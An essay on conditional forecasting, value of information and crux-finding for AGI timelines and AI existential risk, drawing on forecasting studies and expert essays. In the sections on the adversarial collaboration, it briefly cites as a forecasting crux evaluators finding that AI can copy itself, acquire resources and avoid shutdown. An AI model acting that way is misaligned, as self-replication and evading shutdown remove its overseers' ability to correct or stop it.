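The essay describes the models of 2026, so it doesn't answer the question, and she has no reason to drop to 18% yet. But it may change her view of what will happen by 2028. If it persuades her that the chance of a yes is only 20%, and her forecasts after each answer stay the same, her forecast for AGI falls to 0.2 × 48% + 0.8 × 18%, or 24%. The essay's Bayes factor is then about 0.74.

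The same exercise is a useful test of the essay's author. Someone who says AGI needs continual learning, but would give AGI by 2035 the same probability whichever way the question resolved, doesn't believe the limitation affects whether AGI arrives by then.

### How much an answer is worth

Value of information (VOI) measures how much an answer should reduce uncertainty about the main event on average. Entropy is the usual measure of uncertainty. For an event with probability p, it is:

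H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is one bit at 50%, where uncertainty is greatest, and zero at 0% and 100%. The value of a question is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

VOI = H(P(U)) − P(C) × H(P(U | C)) − P(not C) × H(P(U | not C))

For the continual-learning question this is 0.881 − 0.4 × 0.999 − 0.6 × 0.680, or about 0.07 bits. A yes would leave the forecaster less certain, since 48% is closer to 50% than 30% is. The value is still positive because a no would reduce her uncertainty by more than a yes would increase it.

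The next table compares that question with two others for the same forecaster. The last column divides each question's value by 0.881 bits, the highest value any question could have for her.

| Question | Chance of yes | AGI by 2035 if yes | If no | VOI (bits) | Share of her uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long learning test | 40% | 48% | 18% | 0.074 | 8.4% |
| Dramatic but unlikely breakthrough | 1% | 90% | 29.4% | 0.012 | 1.3% |
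| Routine benchmark score | 50% | 32% | 28% | 0.001 | 0.2% |

The breakthrough would triple her forecast, but she is almost sure it won't happen, so asking about it is worth less than a sixth as much as asking about the learning test. The benchmark result is a toss-up, but it would barely change her AGI forecast. A good question needs an uncertain answer and a large effect on the forecast, which rules out many of the examples that essays use. "Models will never do X" is a weak basis for a question if everyone already expects models to fail at X for years.

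### Several questions in a tree

A conditional tree puts questions in sequence and gives a forecast at the end of each branch. Suppose the forecaster adds a second question, asking whether by the end of 2030 an AI system will match experienced scientists at choosing which of two research projects will succeed. She thinks the chance of a yes is 60% if models pass the learning test and 30% if they fail.

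| Learning test, 2028 | Research judgement, 2030 | Chance of this branch | AGI by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 24% | 60% |
| Yes | No | 16% | 30% |
| No | Yes | 18% | 32% |
| No | No | 42% | 12% |

The branches still average to 30%, and the first two average to the 48% she gave before. Together, the two questions are worth 0.122 bits. Separately, they are worth 0.074 and 0.081, which add up to 0.155. The difference is information that the questions share, because success on one makes success on the other more likely. The tree has a branch for each combination of answers, so it doesn't count the shared information twice, but every added question doubles the number of combinations.

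### Do expert interviews produce better questions?

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute (2024) tested whether interviews could produce more informative questions than those already on forecasting sites. They studied the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defining extinction as a fall in the population below 5,000.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts, mostly in AI safety or governance, and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability a lot. Most worked forward through three dates, usually 2030, 2050 and 2070, while the interviewer drew the tree. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose idea became one of the best questions.

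The researchers then turned the ideas into 75 precise questions. One interviewee had imagined AI locking many people out of control of their own affairs. This became a question about, among other things, whether by 2030 AI systems in some country will keep at least 1% of the population from accessing their money for a year, or stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election.

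Eight superforecasters screened the questions, spending about a minute on each. They then rated 13 of them and ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, spending around 20 minutes on each. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). Among questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but that difference could be due to chance (p = .10).

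These ratios are based on the percentage of maximum VOI, calculated as in the last column of the table of three questions above. Using a percentage matters here because the superforecasters put extinction at 0.25% on average, so they had little uncertainty to remove. Somebody who gives an event a 0.1% chance has only 0.011 bits of entropy. A question worth 0.001 bits would remove about 9% of that, but only 0.1% of the uncertainty of somebody who gives the event a 30% chance. Without the correction, every question would seem almost worthless to the people most confident that AI is safe.

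Even the best near-term questions removed little uncertainty. The interview questions averaged 1.2% of the maximum score, and the top one, about people losing control of their money or votes, scored 3.55%. Most of that came from one rater, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but said it would raise his probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, which scored 25%. This implies that half of the extinction risk he saw was in scenarios where the event happens. The other seven raters averaged about 0.5%. Replacing his rating with their average would cut the ratio for near-term questions from nine to about six.

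The raters also changed their minds about the value of asking whether revenue from deep learning will double every two years until 2030. In the one-minute round, every rater said the answer would make no difference. In the longer round, the question ranked second among the near-term questions. Either the extra time helped them see a connection, or the scores are noisy.

The comparison questions were also easy to beat. People on forecasting sites choose questions because they find them interesting, and the popular ones included whether a language model would beat a strong chess player and whether AI would make a film. It would be surprising if a deliberate search for evidence about extinction did no better. A harder test would compare the interview questions with ones that a person who knew the scoring rule wrote in an afternoon. The factor of nine is a rough indication at best, because it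 comes from only eight raters, all of whom had already debated AI risk for weeks in another study.

For timelines, the method is more useful than the list of questions. Answers in 2030 would probably be more informative about AGI by 2035 than about extinction by 2100, because there is less time for other things to intervene. McCaslin and colleagues recommend a version that takes less work, in which each interview produces one or two finished questions. A single reader could likewise write one or two questions from an essay.

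Working through a full tree may also change the starting forecast. The seven superforecasters who did this considered all sixteen combinations of answers to the four top questions. They judged extinction 10.7 times as likely as their average forecast if all four events happened, and 0.3 times as likely if none did. But their average forecast had risen to 0.94%, mostly because one person had moved from 1% to 4.2%. He may have been responding to events in the seven months or more between the surveys, or working through the scenarios may have shown him that his original number was too low.

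### Eight weeks of argument

Superforecasters and AI experts had already failed to converge in the same institute's Persuasion Tournament. Critics suggested that the two sides hadn't spent long enough on each other's arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up in April and May 2023 that gave both sides more time. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds.

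The 11 sceptics included nine superforecasters, and the 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers or generalists familiar with the subject. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Participants debated on a forum, and every fortnight each joined a video call with someone from the other side. They and the staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and staff turned the most promising into forecasting questions.

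The median sceptic began at 0.10% and finished at 0.12%. The median concerned participant went from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. The arguments themselves therefore had even less effect than the change in the medians. The two medians initially differed by a factor of more than 300 in odds, and the concerned group's median shifted by a Bayes factor of 0.75.

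Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this, since in a closing survey each side could summarise the other's best arguments much as the other side stated them. The sceptics said that extinction would require many unlikely steps and that theory without real examples deserves little weight. The concerned side said that making AI safe is a hard unsolved problem and that competition gives companies reasons to be careless.

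The table gives the share of uncertainty that some of the questions would remove for the median member of each group. All of these questions resolve by 2030.

| Crux | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters become more worried about AI | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 0.90% | 1.35% |
| Technologies able to cause extinction come closer | 0.45% | 0% |
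| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 0% | 2.43% |
| Major powers go to war | 0% | 2.04% |
| American economic growth averages more than 4% | 0% | 0% |

For each group, a leading crux concerned the opinions of people it trusts. These questions score well on the formula because a change of mind among careful people suggests that they have seen something important. But the answer doesn't reveal what they saw. If everyone waits for their peers to update first, such a question can keep scoring well while nobody learns anything about AI. The same applies to limitation claims. "Will LeCun change his mind by 2028?" might provide more bits of information than most benchmarks, but a forecaster would still want to know what had persuaded him.

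The best questions for individual participants were more informative than any question was for a whole group. The best question for the median sceptic would remove 9.5% of their uncertainty, and the best for the median concerned participant would remove 5.3%. The 8.4% in the continual-learning example is therefore about as much as a person's best crux would remove in this study, and most questions about AGI by 2035 may well be weaker. Rosenberg and colleagues use base-10 logarithms, so their raw scores need multiplying by 3.3 to give bits, but the percentages are unaffected.

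### Will an answer bring two people together?

A question can be informative to both sides without reducing their disagreement. Value of discrimination (VOD) measures how far an answer should bring two people together. For two forecasts a and b, the disagreement is:

D(a, b) = (a − b) × (log₂ odds of a − log₂ odds of b)

This is the sum of what each person would expect to gain, in a standard score for forecasts, by adopting the other's number if the other were right. The value of discrimination is the disagreement now minus the average disagreement after the answer:

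VOD = D now − P(C) × D if yes − P(not C) × D if no

The two people may disagree about P(C) as well, so the formula uses a compromise, the geometric mean of their odds.

Suppose a second forecaster puts AGI by 2035 at 60% and gives the learning test a 70% chance of a yes. She would go to 72% after a yes and 32% after a no. She and the first forecaster now differ by 30 points, and they would differ by 24 after a yes and 14 after a no, or about 20 on average. The question is expected to remove 51% of their disagreement, measured by D. A question has a negative value of discrimination if it is expected to drive people further apart.

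None of the near-term cruxes in the collaboration came close to that. The crux expected to reduce the disagreement most was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair, the answer should narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

This is partly because a sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to any evidence that would raise her forecast to 1%, so she must expect to learn little. The 70 years between 2030 and 2100 also leave room for each side to explain away a surprise. Both problems are smaller for forecasts of AGI by 2035.

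The collaboration did ask about timelines, and the groups agreed on one of them. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. But the groups disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Convincing a sceptic that AI will soon match professionals would probably not have changed her estimate of extinction risk much, since she already expected AI to do so within the century. An essay about timelines therefore needs different cruxes from an essay about risk.

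### Can language models find the cruxes?

Interviewing experts is slow, so an obvious shortcut is to have a language model suggest the questions. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, measured how well eight models do this, using 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, where prices serve as probabilities. Each model read up to ten news articles about a question and proposed one crux that should resolve within a 30-day window. Another model then searched the news to find out whether and when the crux had resolved. The score depends on how far the market price moved, from its average in the 24 hours before to its average in the 24 hours after:

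score = p′ × log₂(p′ / p) + (1 − p′) × log₂((1 − p′) / (1 − p))

Here p is the price before and p′ the price after. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is useful because only one answer to a question ever comes true, so nobody sees how far the price would have moved on the other. In the continual-learning example, a yes would score 0.102 bits and a no 0.055. Weighted by their chances of 40% and 60%, these average 0.074, which is the VOI. The average score over many questions therefore estimates the value of a model's cruxes, as long as market prices are well calibrated.

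The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits. Picking a random moment in the window would have scored 0.007, because prices move anyway, while picking the best moment with hindsight would have scored 0.129. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 also beat random timing, but by smaller margins that might not be statistically significant after correcting for testing eight models. The other five did not reliably beat random timing. Scores rose with general ability, so newer models probably do better, but the benchmark couldn't include the latest ones because they might have learned the outcomes in training.

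The wording of a question made a large difference to its value. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, one market was on whether any of the jewels would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 generated a question about whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1 generated one about whether they would arrest and charge a suspect. The first question scored 0.135 bits because the arrests moved the market. The second scored 0.002 because the charges came four days later, when traders had already reacted. Questions about AI's limitations have the same problem, because by the time an official evaluator reports that a model can learn on the job, forecasters may have been using that model for months.

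Price changes also reflect whatever else happened that day, which is one reason random timing scores above zero. But the cruxes carried some information. When Dai and colleagues told other models how Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes had resolved, those models' forecasting error, measured by the Brier score, fell from 0.198 to 0.176. The approach suits fast-moving questions better than timelines. A rise from 30% to 33% in the market price of AGI by 2035 would be big news to forecasters but would score only 0.003 bits.

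*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber et al., 2026) tests whether a model can predict what its own forecasts will disagree about. For each of 59 college basketball games, a model read scouting reports on both teams and named the likely cruxes. It also wrote nine separate forecasts from the same reports, and the researchers compared every pair of forecasts to find the factual points on which the two disagreed. They then grouped cruxes that meant the same thing and counted how many groups contained both predicted cruxes and cruxes found in the forecasts.

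In the basketball games, the cruxes the model named overlapped by only 13.4% with the cruxes its forecasts differed over. Assigning each crux to one of the two lists at random would have given an overlap of 39.2%. On 15 questions from Metaculus, the overlap was 39.9%, against 70.9% by chance. An overlap below chance means that the two lists tend to concern different subjects. Before a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, for example, the model named free throws as a possible deciding factor, but its forecasts differed over matters such as how many turnovers Iowa State had forced in an earlier game. Reading the cruxes off one finished forecast worked better, with an overlap of 18.8% against 25.1% by chance in the basketball games, but still missed many of them.

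Reber and colleagues used mostly small models, and they counted trivial and important cruxes equally. They also measured something different from VOI. If every forecaster accepted the four numbers in the continual-learning example, they would all agree, but the question would still be worth 0.07 bits. So a model might name valuable questions that its forecasts don't differ on. Having a model write many forecasts and compare them is a better way to find out why forecasts of AGI diverge than asking it for the cruxes at the start.

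At the Manifest conference in 2023, judges rated a model's cruxes as more informative, on average, than those written by people. Half of a room wrote cruxes for questions such as what share of the world's married couples would be same-sex in 2050, and the other half judged them without knowing that a specially trained GPT-3.5 had written some. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, a post by one of the organisers, calls this a very small tournament, and the judges were scoring their own expected updates, which may have been wrong.

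### Where conditional forecasts mislead

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if an event happens, whether or not the event would cause it. The forecaster who goes from 30% to 48% if models pass the learning test thinks a pass would be a sign of faster progress in general, and a sign is as useful as a cause for updating a timeline. Training a model specifically for that test would make a pass more likely, but it wouldn't make AGI 18 points more likely. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of AI regulation. New rules might make AI safer, but their passage could still make a forecaster more worried, because something alarming probably prompted it. They thought most participants had treated a yes as news about the world in this way, so their results can't show which policies would help.

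People may also picture different things when they imagine a yes. One of the 13 questions that McCaslin and colleagues tested was whether, by 2070, there would be no AI that was both generally capable and aligned with human interests. This was the most informative question for the concerned experts, and a yes raised their average estimate of extinction risk by half. A yes lowered the superforecasters' average estimate by a fifth, probably because they took it to mean that no AGI would exist. Likewise, "models still lack continual learning in 2030" could make one reader imagine stalled research and another imagine powerful systems that use notes instead.

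Many of the superforecasters in the conditional trees study at first gave numbers that broke the averaging rule. Suppose the forecaster had answered 25% for AGI after a no, when the rule required 18%. Her branches would then average 34%, and she would have to decide whether that or her original 30% was the better forecast. A survey can compute the missing branch itself, as the Forecasting Research Institute did. This guarantees consistency but puts all the error into a number that nobody gave. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* instead treats the mismatch as a sign that thinking about the crux has changed the person's mind. That is sensible for helping someone think, but it inflates the question's score. In this example the formula gives 0.046 bits, of which 0.006 comes only from the difference between her two forecasts.

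Nobody knows whether people will update as they say they will. The near-term questions in both of the institute's studies resolve in 2030, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying the same people again then. Until then, the VOI figures describe what people expect to learn. Someone who wrote that their probability would be 18% if a test failed may find reasons in 2028 to call the test unfair. If they depart from the number they wrote down, others can at least see the change and ask what new evidence justified it.

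Two people may divide the same problem differently. The post describes two imaginary forecasters, Arjun and Bernice. Arjun thinks in terms of how competent institutions are in general, so he finds two questions about different crises nearly redundant, while Bernice considers both essential. The same can happen in a dispute about AGI. Someone who thinks all of AI's missing abilities depend on one missing design will treat tests of memory, planning and research judgement as the same question, while a colleague who sees three separate problems will want all the answers. If a researcher gives both of them the same tree, their numbers will differ for reasons the tree can't show. The post suggests that each person draw a tree and then fill in the other's, which would reveal whether they disagree about the probabilities, how much each question matters, or which questions to include.

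## Why expert essays leave out their likelihood ratios

Forecasters would need these methods less often if people who write about AI's limitations said how much their evidence should change a forecast. Most give a date, a probability or a word such as "slightly", and almost none give a Bayes factor. Several essays and a debate from 2025 and 2026 contain clues about why, and psychologists have studied some possible explanations in other fields.

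### What the writers stated

In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis (2025) argued that no known way of improving language models would lead to AGI. His main evidence was that developers had worked on scaffolds (programs wrapped around a model to keep it working towards a goal) and got what he saw as almost no improvement. He thought that if models had any general ability to act on their own, even AutoGPT, a crude scaffold from early 2023, would have brought it out.

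Patel (2025) noted in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI companies were paying to train models in particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. People don't have to rehearse every program they might use, so Patel took the spending as a sign that the companies did not expect models to learn on the job any time soon. He quoted the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who had drawn a similar conclusion from the billions of dollars that companies pay experts to write training examples.

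Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen came closer to an explicit update in their debate of July 2025. Benson-Tilsen understood Demski to give AGI by 2030 a 60% chance. He himself saw less than a 4% chance that the current work of companies like OpenAI would lead to AGI by then. The odds differ by a factor of at least 36, although the gap between their overall forecasts may be smaller, since Benson-Tilsen's figure covers only one route. He asked Demski "how does any of this get you to 60% in 5 years", but neither put a number on any single piece of evidence.

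In October 2025 another sceptic posted an essay on an online forum that put the chance of AGI within seven years well below 0.1%. To bring a reader down from 20% to 0.1%, the evidence would have to be 250 times as probable if AGI is not coming in that time as if it is. Part of the evidence was that AI had not replaced radiologists and that driverless cars had spread more slowly than people predicted, but both could easily be true even if AGI arrives in 2032. The sceptic was also only a little more than 95% confident in the 0.1% figure. If there is a 5% chance that the right figure is 10%, the overall probability is about 0.6%, six times as high.

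| Writer | Forecast | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ruthenis, *A Bear Case* | "5-15 years, at a rough guess" | "strong evidence" |
| Patel, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* | AGI "in the next decade or two" | Quotes Millidge: "updated me slightly" |
| Demski | About 60% by 2030 | One model release "made me update" |
| Benson-Tilsen | Under 4% by 2030 from current work | Not "very strong evidence" that AGI is near |
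| Forum sceptic | Under 0.1% within seven years | Not stated |
| Greenblatt, Redwood Research | From 15% to just under 30% by the end of 2028 | Follows from the two probabilities |

Only Greenblatt gives probabilities from both before and after the same evidence, so readers can work out only his likelihood ratio.

### One essay, many Bayes factors

A reader of *A Bear Case* could try to supply the missing likelihood ratio herself. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that present methods are enough for AGI. She gives AGI by 2035 a 50% chance if they are and 10% if they aren't, which comes to 30% overall. Ruthenis's evidence about scaffolds affects how likely she thinks it is that present methods are enough, so how far she moves from 30% depends on what likelihood ratio she thinks "strong evidence" means.

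Ruthenis also estimates that the missing ideas will take 5 to 15 years. Counted from March 2025, that gives a range of 2030 to 2040, with about half the probability before 2035. If she also accepts that estimate, her chance of AGI by 2035 without present methods rises from 10% to about 50%. Her overall forecast is then about 50%, no matter how strong she thinks the evidence about scaffolds is.

| How she reads the essay | AGI by 2035 | Bayes factor |
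|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1/2 against present methods being enough | 23% | 0.71 |
| Factor of 1/10 | 14% | 0.37 |
| Factor of 1/1,000 | 10% | 0.26 |
| Any of these, plus "5-15 years" | 50% | 2.3 |

The possible factors range from below 1 to above it, and the largest is nine times the smallest, so an essay titled *A Bear Case* could reasonably make her expect AGI sooner. Ruthenis was arguing against people who expected AGI within a few years, and he wrote that it was "pretty likely" we have until 2030. If that means 80%, adopting his view would lower someone's probability of AGI by 2030 from 70% to 20%, which multiplies the odds by about 1/9.

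Ruthenis did say what might prove him wrong, which few writers do. He did not expect AI to solve mathematics, but wrote that if it did, the rest of his predictions might be invalid. AI has since settled some long-standing open problems, though it has not solved all of mathematics, so a reader in December 2026 has good reason to give the essay less weight than it deserved when he wrote it.

### The missing alternative

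Writers often explain only one of the two probabilities that a Bayes factor needs. Ruthenis described why models would need scaffolds if they had no general ability, but he addressed the other case only in his remark about AutoGPT. One commenter argued that language models on their own are almost useless in the way a human genius would be if they couldn't form new memories or stay on task. On this view, models may already have most of general intelligence and need only a few other parts, so AGI could come soon. Developers would then need scaffolds whether AGI was near or far, and the Bayes factor would be close to 1.

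Patel considered the alternative. He granted that a company might train a common skill into its model once, since having every copy learn it separately would be wasteful. But he argued that most jobs depend on company-specific skills, which models have no efficient way to learn. He had what he needed to estimate both probabilities but gave neither, so failing to consider the alternative can't fully explain why he left them out.

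Demski and Benson-Tilsen argued about the alternative at length. Demski compared AI progress to water rising exponentially behind a dam. It was now several feet high, so he thought it might soon overflow. Benson-Tilsen answered that another dam, further upstream, had just opened completely, meaning that models had improved by absorbing a huge stock of human writing. This one-time gain would have produced the same rise whether or not AGI was near, so he thought the likelihood ratio for the models' impressive abilities was close to 1.

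Demski used the same kind of reasoning about the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on roughly as much language as a person learns from. He had believed that the design of these models made them far less efficient learners than people, which implied that none could match GPT-2 on so little data. When models in the challenge did, he gave up the belief. Benson-Tilsen asked what the point was, since GPT-2 is much worse than current models. Both were arguing about how probable a result was under two hypotheses. If they had written the probabilities down, they might have noticed that Demski was testing a claim about efficiency, while Benson-Tilsen wanted to know what the result implied about when AGI will arrive.

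### Mechanisms without dates

Many essays explain why AI fails at something without giving any dates. Patel describes a dinner where a biologist said her work involved judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that his field could easily train a model to do that. Patel answers that it isn't worth building a separate training process for the way each laboratory prepares its slides, while a new employee simply learns it. This explains well why models have not replaced laboratory staff, but it doesn't help anyone estimate when a model will learn the way a new employee does.

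One of Patel's readers accepted the explanation but rejected the date. The reader supposed that continual learning might be 10 to 20 years away at the current pace of research. But if AI could automate nearly all programming within a few years, the reader reasoned, the remaining 5 to 15 years of work might take 1 to 3 years.

The dates in such essays usually come from a separate, much shorter argument. When a commenter asked Ruthenis why he expected the new approach in the 2030s, he said he had roughly estimated how many new ideas were missing and how big they were. He did not give either estimate, though both matter more to a forecast than anything in his essay.

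This explains much of why the essays leave out likelihood ratios. A writer who has shown that models lack an ability has argued for the absence premise, and perhaps for the need premise, but not for the delay premise. But most of these writers committed to dates, so they must have assumed some form of the delay premise and left it out of the essay.

### Unstable estimates and unknown readers

Demski distrusted his own number because it depended on whom he had been talking with. His median date for superintelligence was decades away when he had been talking with Benson-Tilsen and under ten years away when he had been talking with Daniel Kokotajlo. Under the formula from Lindy's law, a median of 20 years implies a 20% chance within five years, and a median of five years implies 50%. The odds differ by a factor of four, which is a larger update than most essays about AI's limitations could justify.

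He also recalled that in 2016 he had privately given 50% to deep learning being the right approach to AGI, because he couldn't decide either way. If deep learning was right, he expected language-based AGI to come first. When language models proved so capable, he was surprised and confused, and concluded that his real probability had been much lower. A reader who had taken the 50% as his prior and compared it with his later forecasts would have calculated the wrong likelihood ratio.

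Other writers are uncertain about one important input. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander calls the rate at which AI will speed up its own development one of the biggest blank spots in his model, and doubts anyone else knows it.

Someone with an unstable forecast can still publish it. Greenblatt calls his own guesses "pretty reflectively unstable", meaning that they tend to shift when he thinks about them again, and he publishes them anyway. Someone whose forecast swings between 20% and 50% could also consistently think that a particular argument is worth a factor of 1/2. This is harder for Demski, whose forecast seems to swing as he reweighs the same arguments, but he could still give a range of factors.

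A writer might also leave out the likelihood ratio because he can't know what his readers already believe. That is a sensible reason not to tell them what to conclude, but it is also a reason to state the ratio, since readers with different forecasts can each apply it to their own. The ratio depends a little on how a reader spreads her probability over later years, and much more on whether she has already taken the evidence into account. A writer could address the second problem in a sentence by stating which facts he assumes the reader already knows.

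### Avoiding blame

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, argues that vague forecasts protect the people who make them. Someone who says that an event "may well" happen can take credit if it does and deny predicting it if it doesn't. A number gives less protection, because many people count a 70% forecast as wrong if the event doesn't happen, although that should occur 30% of the time.

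People who forecast AI know this risk. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland discusses the detailed scenario of superhuman AI that he and his colleagues published in 2025. He says vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific ones give others something to disagree with and build on. He adds that including strange events gives "more ammo for critics". The team wrote two endings partly because they worried that a single one would make them look more confident than they were.

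Dario Amodei's prediction about programming shows how giving a number and a deadline can expose a forecaster to criticism. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. When critics called this false, he answered that it was true inside Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. The critics then argued over whether he had originally meant all code. He avoided being clearly proved right or wrong only because he had been vague about whose code he meant.

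Fear of blame is a poor explanation for these writers' omissions, though. Patel predicted that by 2030 AI companies would earn hundreds of billions of dollars and still not have automated all knowledge work. Ruthenis published a long list of predictions, many of which readers could check within a year. Writers who feared blame would leave out the dates first, because a date is far easier to refute than a Bayes factor. Nobody can show that 1/2 was the wrong factor just by waiting until 2035.

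### Words for writers, numbers for readers

People tend to prefer giving probabilities in words but receiving them in numbers. Erev and Cohen (1990), in *Verbal versus numerical probabilities*, called this the preference paradox, and other researchers have found the same. Words come more easily and seem to suit a rough judgement. The psychologist Ruth Beyth-Marom suggested in 1982 that people may also like words because verbal estimates are harder to check.

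Judging probabilities in words instead of numbers does not seem to make people much less accurate. Wallsten, Budescu and Zwick (1993), in *Comparing the Calibration and Coherence of Numerical and Verbal Probability Judgments*, found that people scored almost the same either way, though they were more overconfident in words. Most of the error arises when someone else interprets the words.

In 1951 American intelligence analysts reported that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw the report, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The colleagues who had agreed to the phrase told him they had meant anything from 20% to 80%. Ten years later the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took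 as encouragement.

An official scale for probability words helps only if readers see it. *Verbal Probabilities* (2019) describes an experiment with 924 people on the scale that American intelligence agencies use. Without guidance, people's interpretations matched the official meaning 32% of the time on average. Printing the range in brackets after the word raised this to 66%, while a link to the full scale helped little.

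Millidge's "slightly" is harder to interpret than any word on that scale, because it describes a change in a probability he didn't state. Someone at 30% might take it to mean a fall to 29% or to 20%, which correspond to factors of 0.95 and 0.58. A preference for words over numbers probably explains the missing factors better than fear of blame does, because it would lead writers to leave out a factor even when they faced no blame for giving one.

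### Do audiences punish precision?

Writers may fear that a precise number will make them look foolish or falsely scientific. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, tested how stating a probability in words or in numbers affects a forecaster's credibility. When a forecaster gave an event a low probability, numbers protected credibility better if the event happened, and words did better if it didn't. When the forecast probability was high, the format made no difference.

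Their explanation is that "unlikely" leads people not to expect the event, while "20%" draws their attention to the chance that it will happen. This suggests that if AGI does not arrive by 2030, a sceptic who called it "unlikely" will look better than one who said 15%, and if it does arrive, the first sceptic will look worse. A sceptic who is confident of being right therefore has some reason to prefer the word. But audiences in the experiments did not judge forecasters more harshly just for being precise.

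Numbers can also change what people do with a forecast. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments with national security professionals. Those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. But when the professionals estimated the probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were worst at estimating. Publishing a likelihood ratio may therefore help an essay's readers more than its author.

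Carlini (2025) left technical arguments out of *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* because he suspects that most people choose a conclusion and then look for evidence to support it. He argued only for wide margins of error. If he is right, stating a likelihood ratio will change few minds, but it will still make it easier to see when somebody has chosen evidence to fit a conclusion.

### What rounding costs

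Writing "unlikely" instead of 17% rounds a forecast. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) measured how much accuracy this rounding loses. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 questions about world politics between 2011 and 2015, in the tournaments that produced the superforecasters. They replaced each forecast with the midpoint of one of a few ranges, then compared Brier scores before and after. A Brier score measures the squared gap between a forecast and what happened, so higher scores are worse.

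| Scale after rounding | Average error rises, all forecasters | Average error rises, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two ranges, as in "we judge that" | 31% | 562% |
| Three ranges: low, medium and high | 12% | 236% |
| Seven equal ranges | 2% | 40% |
| Seven ranges on the official American scale | 0.7% | 6% |

Superforecasters lose the most accuracy from rounding because they are often nearly certain and right. Rounding a correct 98% forecast down to 83% multiplies its error by about 70. A few such questions pull up the averages, but rounding to two ranges more than doubled the superforecasters' error even on the median question. Rounding to seven equal ranges made them less accurate everywhere on the scale, not only at the extremes.

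Most people would thus lose very little by using seven well-defined words, provided that readers knew the definitions. Writers on AI rarely use a defined scale, and a coarse scale hides small updates first. Greenblatt's forecast for full automation rose from 15% to about 26%, which doubled the odds. On the scale with seven equal ranges, both figures count as "very unlikely", so readers who saw only the words could not tell that his forecast had changed.

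The forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before the questions closed, and Friedman and colleagues say their data can't show whether precision helps over several years. A forecaster probably can't tell 23% from 25% for AGI by 2035, but it would be surprising if she couldn't tell 15% from 30%. An essay that says only "unlikely" hides both differences.

### Objections to giving numbers at all

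Some critics think experts should leave the numbers out. John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes both doubted that anyone could calculate probabilities without plenty of data on similar cases, and AGI will arrive for the first time only once. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) cites the answer that every event is unique in some way, so whether it has similar cases depends on how one groups events. The rounding results are a more practical answer, because each question about world politics was also unique, and rounding the forecasters' precise numbers still destroyed information.

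Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a stronger case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). A probability can rest on the record of similar events, as with car insurance, or on a well-tested theory, as with the path of an asteroid. They argued that estimates of extinction from AI have neither and are only personal judgements. Nor can anyone check whether forecasters are good at very small probabilities, because scoring hardly penalises someone who gives 1% to events that really have a 1 in 10,000 chance.

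Much of this applies less to timelines. Typical forecasts of AGI by 2035 are not close to zero, so large errors in them would show up in scores on similar questions. Related forecasts, such as those of benchmark results, resolve within a year or two. We can also check which of the limitations that experts named in 2020 still hold, which gives a crude record of similar cases. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has shown skill at forecasting AI a decade ahead, so a published likelihood ratio is a judgment rather than a measurement. It still shows how strongly the writer thinks the argument should change a forecast, which lets others dispute it.

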